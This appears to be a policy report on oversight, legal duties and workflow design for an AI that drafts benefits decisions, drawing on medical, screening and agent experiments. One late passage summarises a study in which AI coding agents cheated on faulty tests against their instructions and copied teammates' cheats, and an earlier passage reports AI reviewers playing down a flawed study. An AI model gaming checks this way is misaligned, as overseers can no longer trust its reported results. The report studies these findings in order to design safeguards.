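| A person alone would have been right | The AI and whoever designed the flagging rule | The AI and whoever designed the flagging rule |

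The test of the scheme used chest X-rays, with a weak image-recognition model as the AI and a stronger one standing in for the doctor. Of 158 errors, the stronger model would have avoided 73. It would also have made the other 85, and the AI had flagged only 2 of those. The "doctor" was therefore responsible for 2 of the 158 errors.

The scheme is harsh on the rule's designer, who gets a share of the blame for 83 errors that flagging would not have prevented. It also has no separate category for errors a reviewer makes because the AI's draft misled them, though automation bias makes such errors likely. An AI can't be held accountable, so in practice the organisations that built and chose it have to take its share of the blame.

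Under the benefits office's plan for 30 hours of daily checking, about 23 wrong letters went out each day, and about 6 of them were unflagged grants that nobody had read. Since no caseworker read those six, the person who wrote the review rule is the one who can answer for them.

### The case for one named person

If a caseworker, a rule designer, a software team and a supplier all share responsibility, each can blame the others, and the claimant has nobody to call. Staff can also take less care because they assume somebody else is responsible, a risk that experts consulted by Nair and colleagues ranked among the most serious in radiotherapy planning.

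In *The Integrator Advantage*, Koch and Wellbrock (2026) argue that people should stay responsible for whatever AI agents do. They want each agent to have a one-page charter that names its human owner, lists what it may and may not do, and explains how to shut it down. Their paper is conceptual and reports no field data, so it can't show that named owners reduce errors.

A named person can also become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they had little control over. The risk is highest when the office names a caseworker, who can't change the staffing, the review rule or the AI version. It is lower with the head of claims, who controls the budget and can overrule the others. The head of claims can answer for a wrong letter without being to blame for it, just as a hospital's director answers for a mistake on a ward.

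Naming a job rather than an individual as responsible keeps the answer current when people leave. According to Yorke, the records that British public bodies publish about their AI tools must name an accountable role, not a person.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to judge who qualifies for benefits. Under Article 14, the provider must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can notice malfunctions, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Giving caseworkers 1.8 minutes per draft and no practical way to reject one would hardly meet that standard, especially given how many errors reviewers miss in experiments.

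Article 26 also requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. They must suspend the system if they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The amending law took effect on July 27, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's guide. The new dates are:

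| Systems | High-risk duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as deciding on benefits | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
| Public authorities' systems already in service when the duties start | August 2, 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly |

The article on existing systems doesn't define a significant change, so an office that replaces its model every year could come under the rules well before 2030.

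The amendments also weakened a duty that already applied. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they must take measures to support that knowledge but need not guarantee any particular level.

The EU's data protection law already generally prohibits decisions with legal effects that are based solely on automated processing. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a credit agency's score could count as such a decision if a lender relied heavily on it. Chiodo and colleagues read the case as a warning that adding a person isn't enough if that person only passes on the machine's result. A caseworker who signs every draft could be in the same position as the lender.

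### The airline that blamed its chatbot

Ordinary law can settle who pays without special rules for AI. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, used a chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for flights. According to the chatbot, customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Its answer linked to a page that ruled out refunds after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

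In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers shouldn't have to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

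The case is a weak precedent because small-claims rulings of this kind don't bind the courts, and Air Canada submitted little evidence, not even the contract terms it relied on. A benefits claimant would also normally appeal instead of suing. But under the tribunal's reasoning, an office couldn't excuse a wrong letter by showing that its AI gets the same claim right on most runs.

The ruling doesn't cover how an organisation should share the cost with its AI supplier. Chiodo and colleagues suggest British asbestos cases as a model. Many workers who developed a fatal cancer had been exposed to asbestos by several employers, and nobody could prove which exposure caused it. In 2006, Britain's highest court made each employer liable in proportion to the worker's exposure there. Later that year, Parliament changed the rule for this disease so that a victim could recover full compensation from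 any one employer, which could then claim shares from the others. Parliament's version would suit benefits claimants better, because they could collect from the agency, which could then pursue the AI provider.

### Who tests, and who sets the pass mark?

Besides the labelling experiment, Yorke analysed 37 official documents on AI in public services, 19 from the UK and 18 from the EU:

| Question | UK documents | EU documents |
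|---|---|---|
| Who tests the AI? | Mainly the public body that uses it | Mainly the provider |
| Who sets the pass mark? | The public body | The provider, in advance |
| Must answers stay the same from run to run? | Non-binding guidance recommends checking | Performance must be consistent, but no measure is named |
| Who answers for the output? | The public body, even if it bought the tool | The deployer for its use of the system, the provider for the system's compliance |
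| Who pauses the AI? | Guidance covers this, but not binding rules | The deployer must, if it suspects certain risks |

The contrast exists partly because most of the UK documents are guidance, while the EU set includes binding law. In the EU, a public body can be both provider and deployer if it builds a system on a bought-in model and puts it into service under its own name, so the benefits office could have the provider's duties too.

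A guide by public audit offices recommends running the same prompt several times, and a UK testing framework recommends looking for inconsistent answers to similar prompts. Neither sets a standard measure of inconsistency or explains what to do when an answer changes. An office could follow both, find that 5% of its decisions change between runs, and still not know whether it may go ahead.

Pass marks are similarly loose. In the UK framework's example, a tool passes if reviewers find more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. In the benefits office, that could allow nearly 200 bad drafts in every 1,000, and probably more, since reviewers accept some drafts that are wrong. The UK's template for publishing details of AI tools also lets bodies leave the model specification blank for some off-the-shelf products, so the public may not know which version a test covered.

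Yorke studied what the documents require, not what organisations do, and left out the national guidance of EU member states. AI assistants helped code the documents. Yorke checked every entry but reports no comparison with a second human coder.

Yorke proposes a short assurance record for each use of AI. It would state the version and set-up tested, the cases left out of the test, the review rule, who is responsible for the assessment, and what should trigger further action. Nobody has tested whether such records help.

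### What the contract should settle

The amended AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers, including the company whose model it uses. The agreement must cover the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. A benefits office that counts as the provider would need such an agreement with its model supplier. Any office that rents a model should settle several points in its contract:

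- **Version changes.** The notice period should be long enough for the office to test the new version, run it silently and release it in stages, with the old version still available. Sixty days is tight. The supplier should also give notice of changes that leave the model's name the same, such as new default settings.
- **Logs.** For each draft, the log should record the model version, the instructions, the documents the AI read, the output, and what the caseworker changed. The office should keep these logs until the last possible appeal, which may be longer than the Act's six months.
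- **Incidents.** Each side should have to report a fault to the other within a fixed number of days. The Act's reporting rules cover serious incidents, which may not include a few hundred wrong letters, so the contract needs its own definition.
- **Accuracy.** "Nine correct decisions in ten" needs a stated set of claims, a sample size and somebody to do the marking. On a test of 200 claims, a system that is right only 87% of the time would reach 90% about one time in eight.
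- **Costs.** The contract should state what share of compensation the supplier pays, and for which faults.

A single office has little power to change a large AI company's standard terms. It may do better by buying jointly with other agencies, or by running its own copy of a model, as Colorado's agency did. The office needs to find out whether a supplier's terms rule out high-risk uses before it builds anything.

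### The power to stop, and a table of owners

Someone on duty needs the authority to switch the AI off without asking permission. Chiodo and colleagues illustrate the danger with the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame in Paris. The warning system there used no AI but depended on people. An employee on his third day received an alarm that didn't give the exact location, and a guard went to the wrong attic. The employee then tried to phone his manager instead of the fire brigade, but the manager didn't answer. More than 30 minutes passed between the first alarm and the call to the brigade.

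Whoever has the power to stop the AI must also be able to use it without creating an unmanageable backlog. If the benefits office switched off its AI completely, its caseworkers would have 30 hours a day for claims that take nine minutes each. They could decide 200 of the day's 1,000 claims, and the other 800 would join the queue every day. A manager facing that backlog would hesitate to switch off the AI. Switching it off only for claims with medical evidence, about 80 a day, would take 12 hours of caseworkers' time and leave 18 for checking other drafts. The office should therefore build the switch so that it can turn off the AI for one type of claim at a time, and should practise using it.

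The owners also have to keep each other informed because, as Yorke's experiment showed, editing the prompt can change how many outputs the review rule flags. In this table, the quality manager has no speed targets, because those would give the manager a reason to review fewer drafts.

| What needs an owner | Owner | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome | Head of claims | Set staffing and targets, correct wrong decisions, and answer to claimants and auditors |
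| The review rule | Quality manager | Decide which drafts a person reads, and reset the rule after any change to the AI |
| The AI version | Head of the AI team | Test, refuse or reverse any change to the model, prompt or settings, and tell the quality manager about it |
| The power to stop | Duty manager on each shift | Switch off the AI for one type of claim or for all, then inform the head of claims |
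| Each signature | Caseworker | Read the file, and correct or reject the draft without penalty |
| Compensation | The agency | Pay the claimant, then recover the supplier's share under the contract |

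## Can process design keep a team's results steady when the AI's outputs vary?

The head of claims is responsible for results that depend on an AI component and on caseworkers, and both can change from month to month. Engineers have long dealt with unreliable parts, and their methods are the best reason to think a good process could still keep the results steady.

### Reliable results from unreliable parts

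In 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann showed that a computing machine whose parts sometimes fail can still give reliable answers if it runs several copies of each part and takes the majority answer. If three parts fail independently and each is right 80% of the time, the majority answer is right 89.6% of the time. Engineers combine this redundancy with checks, which detect a fault and repeat the step, and with limits, such as a fuse that cuts the current whichever appliance has failed. These methods don't require anyone to know why a part failed, so they might also work for an AI component that gives different answers on different days.

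Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, in *Five Degrees of Separation*, apply redundancy to decisions that people share with AI. In an arrangement they call displacement, a person and the AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides without seeing either answer. Suppose people are right with probability H, the AI is right with probability A, and all three judge independently. The formula for the accuracy of the result then simplifies to

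accuracy = H² + 2H(1 − H)A

If two people are each right with probability H and make errors independently, both would be right in H² of cases and they would disagree in 2H(1 − H). The AI in effect has the casting vote when they would disagree, so its accuracy matters only in those cases. If each person is right 80% of the time, that is 32% of cases. A new version that cut the AI's accuracy from 80% to 70% would lower the accuracy of the result from 89.6% to 86.4%, a drop of 3.2 percentage points, or about a third of the AI's own drop. Even an AI that was right only half the time would leave the result at 80%, the same as one person working alone.

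This steadiness takes more staff time. If people and the AI are each right 80% of the time, a second person has to decide 32% of claims, so 1,000 claims a day need 1,320 human decisions. At nine minutes each, that is 198 hours a day, compared with 150 if one caseworker decided each claim without AI. With 30 staff hours a day, the benefits office could handle only about 150 claims this way. As with any second check, the gain also shrinks if the judges make the same mistakes.

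### People adapt to the AI

The formula also treats people's accuracy as a constant. That is doubtful when a caseworker reads the AI's drafts, because how carefully people read depends partly on how often the AI has been wrong. These invented figures show what can happen to 1,000 drafts:

| Situation | AI's error rate | Catch rate | Wrong letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 5% | 60% | 20 |
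| Better version, reviewers as careful as before | 3% | 60% | 12 |
| Better version, reviewers relax | 3% | 20% | 24 |
| Next version is as bad as the old one, reviewers still relaxed | 5% | 20% | 40 |

If reviewers kept catching the same share of errors, the better version would cut wrong letters from 20 to 12. If they relaxed and caught only 20%, the office would send 24. They would have to catch at least a third of the errors for the office to do no worse than before. The greater danger is that a later version is wrong 5% of the time again and nobody notices. The office would then send 40 wrong letters, twice as many as with an equally bad AI and careful reviewers.

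We don't know how much real reviewers would relax. The volunteers in Jeremy Wolfe's search experiment missed more targets as targets became rarer, but their catch rate fell much less than in the table. Anthropic's paid testers, however, missed most dangerous commands from the start and caught even fewer later in a session. Habits can also mislead people who are still paying attention, as happened in the box-sorting game when workers received a more accurate AI that made unfamiliar errors.

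Supporters of process design can reply that the catch rate is partly under the office's control. The office can plant errors to see when the rate falls, and practice without the AI may slow the decline. It can also arrange the work so that the first person never sees the AI's answer and so can't rely on it.

### Who looks at each case, and when

Several research teams have changed a whole workflow and measured the results. None replaced the AI partway through, so their results are evidence about how to design a process around a given AI, and only indirectly about how well that process would work with a new one.

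Cabitza and colleagues ran four medical studies, in which 14 radiologists judged knee scans, 44 medical staff and students judged heart traces, 16 orthopaedic doctors judged spine X-rays, and 256 specialists and trainees judged short endoscopy videos. The AI's accuracy stayed fixed within each study. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions:

| Arrangement | Knee scans | Heart traces | Spine X-rays | Endoscopy |
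|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 76 | 54 | 79 | 77 |
| AI alone | 80 | 70 | 78 | 82 |
| Person sees the case and the AI's answer together | 84 | 82 | – | – |
| Person decides, then sees the AI's answer and can change their mind | 77 | 66 | 88 | 80 |
| Second person decides if the first person and the AI disagree | 87 | 63 | 89 | 85 |

Displacement, where people never see the AI's answer, came first in three of the four studies, although its lead on the spine X-rays was too small to be meaningful. It did badly on heart traces because people were right only 54% of the time, so the second person's answer was barely better than a guess. The formula predicted this closely, at 64% against an observed 63%. It was less accurate for endoscopy, where Cabitza and colleagues predicted 89% and found 85%.

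Cabitza and colleagues simulated the displacement arrangement by drawing two people's recorded first answers at random, so no doctor worked in it. In a real clinic, a second doctor who received only disputed cases would soon realise that somebody had disagreed with the AI, and might judge those cases differently. The arrangement also needed between 1.26 and 1.39 human decisions per case, so part of its gain came from extra staff time.

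The other rows are evidence against having people decide before they see the AI's answer, the usual remedy for anchoring. In the two studies that tested both orders, people did better when they saw the AI's answer from the start, by 7 points on knee scans and 16 on heart traces. In three of the four studies, people who decided first and then saw the AI's answer did worse than the AI alone. Cabitza and colleagues still prefer having people decide first where this reduces accuracy only slightly, as with the spine X-rays, because it gives people more practice.

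MASAI, a Swedish trial, tested in routine care a workflow in which AI sorted mammograms by risk. Researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every examination, or to screening with AI. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, and a second radiologist read only those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and the software marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk examinations.

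The detection and workload figures below come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, and the others from the trial's final report, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*:

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
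| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading by radiologists | 44.2% less | – |

Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They are the closest thing in screening to an escaped error. There were 82 with AI and 93 without, which Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes as a 12% reduction. Chance could explain the difference, since the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. That range just meets the trial's aim of showing that AI-supported screening was at most 20% worse. The increase in cancers found at screening is better established.

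Most of the reduction in workload comes from the sorting rule. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review, reports that about 90% of examinations went to a single reader. That averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 readings per examination instead of 2, or 45% fewer. It also reports that screening programmes in Germany and Denmark found more cancers with AI, though neither comparison was randomised.

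The MASAI team also planned for radiologists to adapt to the AI. According to Medical Device Network, the team showed them the risk scores to create a "beneficial bias", so that they would raise fewer false alarms on low-risk scans and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. This helps as long as the scores stay trustworthy. If a new version scored some scans with cancer as low-risk, those scans would get no second reader and less attention from the first.

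The trial used one version of the software, Transpara 1.7, which normally gives the same image the same score, so it involved little run-to-run variation and no version change. Its last participants joined in December 2022, and the final results appeared in early 2026, after US regulators had cleared a newer version in December 2024. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, 2026) compared the risk scores from versions 1.7 and 2.1 on 117,709 past Norwegian examinations. Such a comparison can show which scans would lose their second reader after an upgrade, but not how radiologists would read them.

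### Structured work and fixed gates

MASAI's workflow decides who reads each scan, while other workflows also shape how people do the work. In *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (Ma, Jazmati and colleagues, 2026), 800 online participants prepared for a negotiation over food deliveries to a refugee camp. Each had 15 minutes with 15 documents, then answered written questions using only their notes and any AI material they had. Their coverage score was the average share of the points in an expert answer that their own answer included. Two experienced negotiators drew up the points, and a language model marked the answers after the researchers had tested its marking against the negotiators' own.

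The researchers randomly gave participants one of four set-ups. The two structured ones used a framework that professional negotiators use, with headings such as shared ground and points that a side can't concede. Effort and ownership (the feeling that the work is one's own) are on scales from 1 to 7:

| Set-up | Average coverage | Standard deviation of coverage | Effort | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
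| Documents and notes, no AI | 26.5% | 14.4 | 6.39 | 5.91 |
| AI chat | 28.8% | 12.9 | 6.35 | 5.52 |
| AI chat, with a framework that the AI had already filled in | 29.8% | 14.3 | 6.55 | 5.23 |
| AI chat, with an empty framework that filled up as the person asked questions | 33.0% | 16.9 | 6.17 | 5.10 |

AI raised coverage by 3.7 points on average, and the two structured set-ups together did 2.4 points better than plain chat. The 3.2-point gap between the structured set-ups could be due to chance (p = 0.06). Participants who built up the framework themselves found the preparation less tiring than those who received it complete.

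For an office that wants steady results, the standard deviations matter more than the averages. The set-up with the highest average also had the widest spread, noticeably wider than plain chat. What participants got from it depended on what they asked, and some asked much more than others. When everyone was given the same completed analysis, the spread was about the same as with no AI. However, people with more negotiating experience did better without AI, while with it, experience made no detectable difference.

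The framework helped only with what it covered. It had no heading for the risks of a proposed deal, and none of the AI set-ups produced a detectable improvement on that question. Participants rarely used the AI to test its own claims, and only 72 of their 2,992 messages asked it to check, defend or correct something. Ma and colleagues used the same AI models throughout. Fewer than half of the 1,712 people who entered the study finished and qualified for the analysis. The share who finished differed between set-ups, so some of the differences in results may reflect who dropped out.

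Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested stricter controls. They had AI agents carry out complete social-science studies, from choosing a question to drafting a paper, in 200 runs on four datasets. In half the runs, the agents worked without interruption. In the other half, conventional code handled the data and statistics, and a person had to approve the research question, the method (before anyone saw the final results) and publication. Expert reviewers found critical failures in 72% of the uninterrupted runs and 16% of the controlled ones.

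All the runs used one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The experiment ran each arm 25 times per dataset, so it captured run-to-run variation, which makes it more relevant here than the medical studies. The controlled workflow was also steadier across different kinds of data, failing in 12% to 20% of runs, compared with 64% to 88% for the uninterrupted agents. The gap was widest on records from Qing-dynasty China, a subject the model's training data probably covered least.

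A further 80 runs on two of the datasets separated the effects of the gates and the code, with 20 runs in each cell:

| | Human gates | No gates |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional code for the data | 20% failed | 35% failed |
| AI-written code for the data | 45% failed | 70% failed |

The difference between 20% and 35% is only three runs, so the separate effect of the gates is uncertain. The gap between having both controls and having neither is much less likely to be due to chance.

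The 16% also depends on how Zhu and colleagues counted. They recorded a success when a person refused to approve a flawed study, because the flaw went no further. In 35 of the 100 controlled runs, the method didn't meet the reviewers' standard for credible evidence, yet only 16 runs counted as failures. A benefits office couldn't count this way, because stopping a bad draft protects the claimant from a wrong letter but leaves the claim undecided. The researchers didn't measure how long people spent at the gates or how closely they read, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gates would still work after a year of routine approvals.

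One of the runs shows how the controls can support each other without anyone having to trust the AI's judgement of its own method. An AI-designed study of rural health insurance in China compared groups that were already diverging before the insurance began. A standard statistical test, run by conventional code, exposed the problem. The AI reviewers at first played it down, but the person at the publication gate refused to approve the study.

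### When the AI misses an error, and when a check catches one

A workflow is less sensitive to the AI if staff also look where the AI has found nothing. Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated this for American food aid in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*. From October 2027, a state must pay part of the cost of benefits if its payment error rate (overpayments plus underpayments, as a share of all benefits) is 6% or more. In the official data, 27 jurisdictions (26 states and Washington, D.C.) started at or above 6%.

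Chohlas-Wood compared three ways of checking cases before payment. Reviewers could start with the cases that a statistical model rated riskiest, check only the specific errors that an AI flagged, or check all the flags and then review the unflagged cases in order of risk. The main version of the simulation assumed that the AI flags 80% of the errors visible in the file, such as a wage that someone copied wrongly from a payslip. It can't flag a job that the applicant never mentioned. The table shows how many of the 27 jurisdictions got below 6% when the AI's detection rate changed:

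| Share of visible errors that the AI flags | AI flags alone | AI flags, then ordinary review |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17 | 25 |
| 80% | 19 | 26 |
| 100% | 21 | 27 |

The combined approach also depended less than flags alone on which kinds of error the AI could detect. Under narrower assumptions about those errors, flags alone succeeded in 14 jurisdictions and the combination in 25. Under broader assumptions, both succeeded in 27. Ordinary review without AI succeeded in 25, so most of the steadiness came from the review that didn't rely on the AI. The AI mainly made the work cheaper. Where ordinary review and the combination both succeeded, ordinary review typically cost about seven times as much.

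The combination was more sensitive to reviewers' performance. When reviewers corrected only 60% of the genuine errors that the AI flagged, instead of 80%, it succeeded in 24 of the 27 jurisdictions. A missed flag did less harm than a failed correction because cases without flags still went to ordinary review, while reviewers did not search flagged cases for other errors. Letting them do so brought all 27 jurisdictions below 6%, but usually at a higher cost.

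In this simulation, Chohlas-Wood took real error records and randomly chose which ones an imaginary AI would flag. Reviewers' success rates were also held constant however good the AI was, an assumption disputed in the case against process design. The lowest rate tested, 60%, is above the catch rates in the four experiments on reviewing AI work, although checking one specific flag should be easier than searching a whole draft.

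A check can also fail to contain an error. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes teams made up entirely of AI agents solving programming problems that each contained one faulty test. The only way to pass that test was to cheat, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted by an automatic check.

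Rejecting the cheats only partly solved the problem. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and the next agent then saw the cheat in the shared record, nearly always labelled as rejected. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents (34%) cheated. Vaid suggests that the record shows agents a working method as well as what the group tolerates, so the next agent can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test.

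The timing of a warning also mattered. When an agent posted a warning about the faulty test before anyone had labelled the cheat, 20% of the others cheated, compared with 82% when the same warning came after the check had accepted the cheat. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. Models also differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

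Vaid kept the version and settings of each model fixed, but the agents' error rate still changed because it depended on the material other steps gave them. All the tasks were programming problems and no people took part, so the percentages don't measure how caseworkers would perform. But many offices let an AI component read earlier drafts as examples. If the benefits office does this, it could remove rejected drafts from the AI's material instead of only marking them as rejected. Vaid proposes testing whether removal stops the copying, which none of the 17 experiments tested.

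### Strict procedures or room for judgement?

Strict procedures look like the obvious way to get steady results, but a procedure that suits one version of the AI may not suit the next. Suppose the office gives caseworkers a list of the AI's five most common faults. With the list, they find 90% of the faults on it but only 20% of any others. Caseworkers who read freely find 60% of all faults. These figures are invented, and each row assumes 50 errors in 1,000 drafts:

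| Share of the AI's errors that are on the list | Wrong letters, using the list | Wrong letters, reading freely |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, when the office writes the list | 12 | 20 |
| 30%, after a version change | About 30 | 20 |

The list works better than free reading until the AI changes, and then it works much worse. Free reading isn't steady either, because it depends on attention, which can fade. Ma and colleagues' experiment has a milder version of the list's problem, since the framework improved several parts of the preparation but didn't help with the risks it left out.

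Little research addresses how much discretion to give staff. The working paper *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) reviewed 120 studies of work with AI and related technology and found only 14 on who holds the authority to decide and 4 on how organisations divide tasks between people and AI. The search focused on industry, so it may have missed studies from other fields, including medicine.

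It is reasonable to set strict rules where individual judgement adds nothing. Conventional software can do the sums, keep the steps in order and block unsigned letters. This fits Zhu and colleagues' results, where moving the data work to conventional code seemed to help at least as much as the human gates. Caseworkers need more freedom in deciding what to look for in a file, because a claim may contain something nobody foresaw. They could start with the list of faults and then read the evidence for themselves. After each AI update, the office could rewrite the list using the test claims that the new version gets wrong.

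Staff also need a permitted way to depart from the procedure. The intensive care nurses who broke the prescription rule had a good reason, but they had to hide it, so managers couldn't learn from it. If caseworkers can skip a step and record why, the office can see from a cluster of similar reasons that the procedure no longer fits the work.

### What an office can set, and what it can only watch

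An office can influence the AI's error rate, the share of errors that caseworkers catch and the mix of claims that arrives, but it can't set them, and it learns their values only from samples, often weeks late. The most it can do is decide in advance how to respond to a bad result. For example, if caseworkers catch fewer than half of the planted errors two weeks in a row, the quality manager could cut the number of drafts each person checks and tell the duty manager to switch off the AI for the riskiest claims.

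Limits, records and the means of recovery are different, because the office can fix them whatever the AI does. The value of a limit shows up in the number of people a bad version reaches:

extra wrong letters = letters per week × rise in the escaped error rate × weeks until someone stops it

Suppose a new version raises the escaped error rate from 4% to 6%. The cautious CUSUM chart takes an average of 5.5 weeks to detect the rise. If all 5,000 letters a week depend on the new version, the office sends 550 extra wrong letters in that time. If the office had limited the new version to a tenth of claims, and the quality team had still rechecked 200 of those each week, it would have sent 55 extra wrong letters. The limit doesn't make the AI more accurate, and it delays the benefit when a new version is better.

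The work needed to correct a fault depends on what the office has recorded. In 5.5 weeks the office decides 27,500 claims, and rechecking them all at nine minutes each would take 4,125 hours. If the fault affects only claims with medical evidence, and the log shows which claims those are and which version drafted each letter, the office has to reopen about 2,200 claims, which takes 330 hours.

Recovery also needs staff who can still decide claims without the AI, and the authority to reopen decisions without waiting for appeals. Recovery can restore a missing payment, but it can't give back a flat the claimant has already lost. If the office has only 30 hours a day for checking, 330 hours would take up all of its checking time for eleven working days. The head of claims therefore has to set aside staff time for this in advance, or decide which other checks will stop during recovery.
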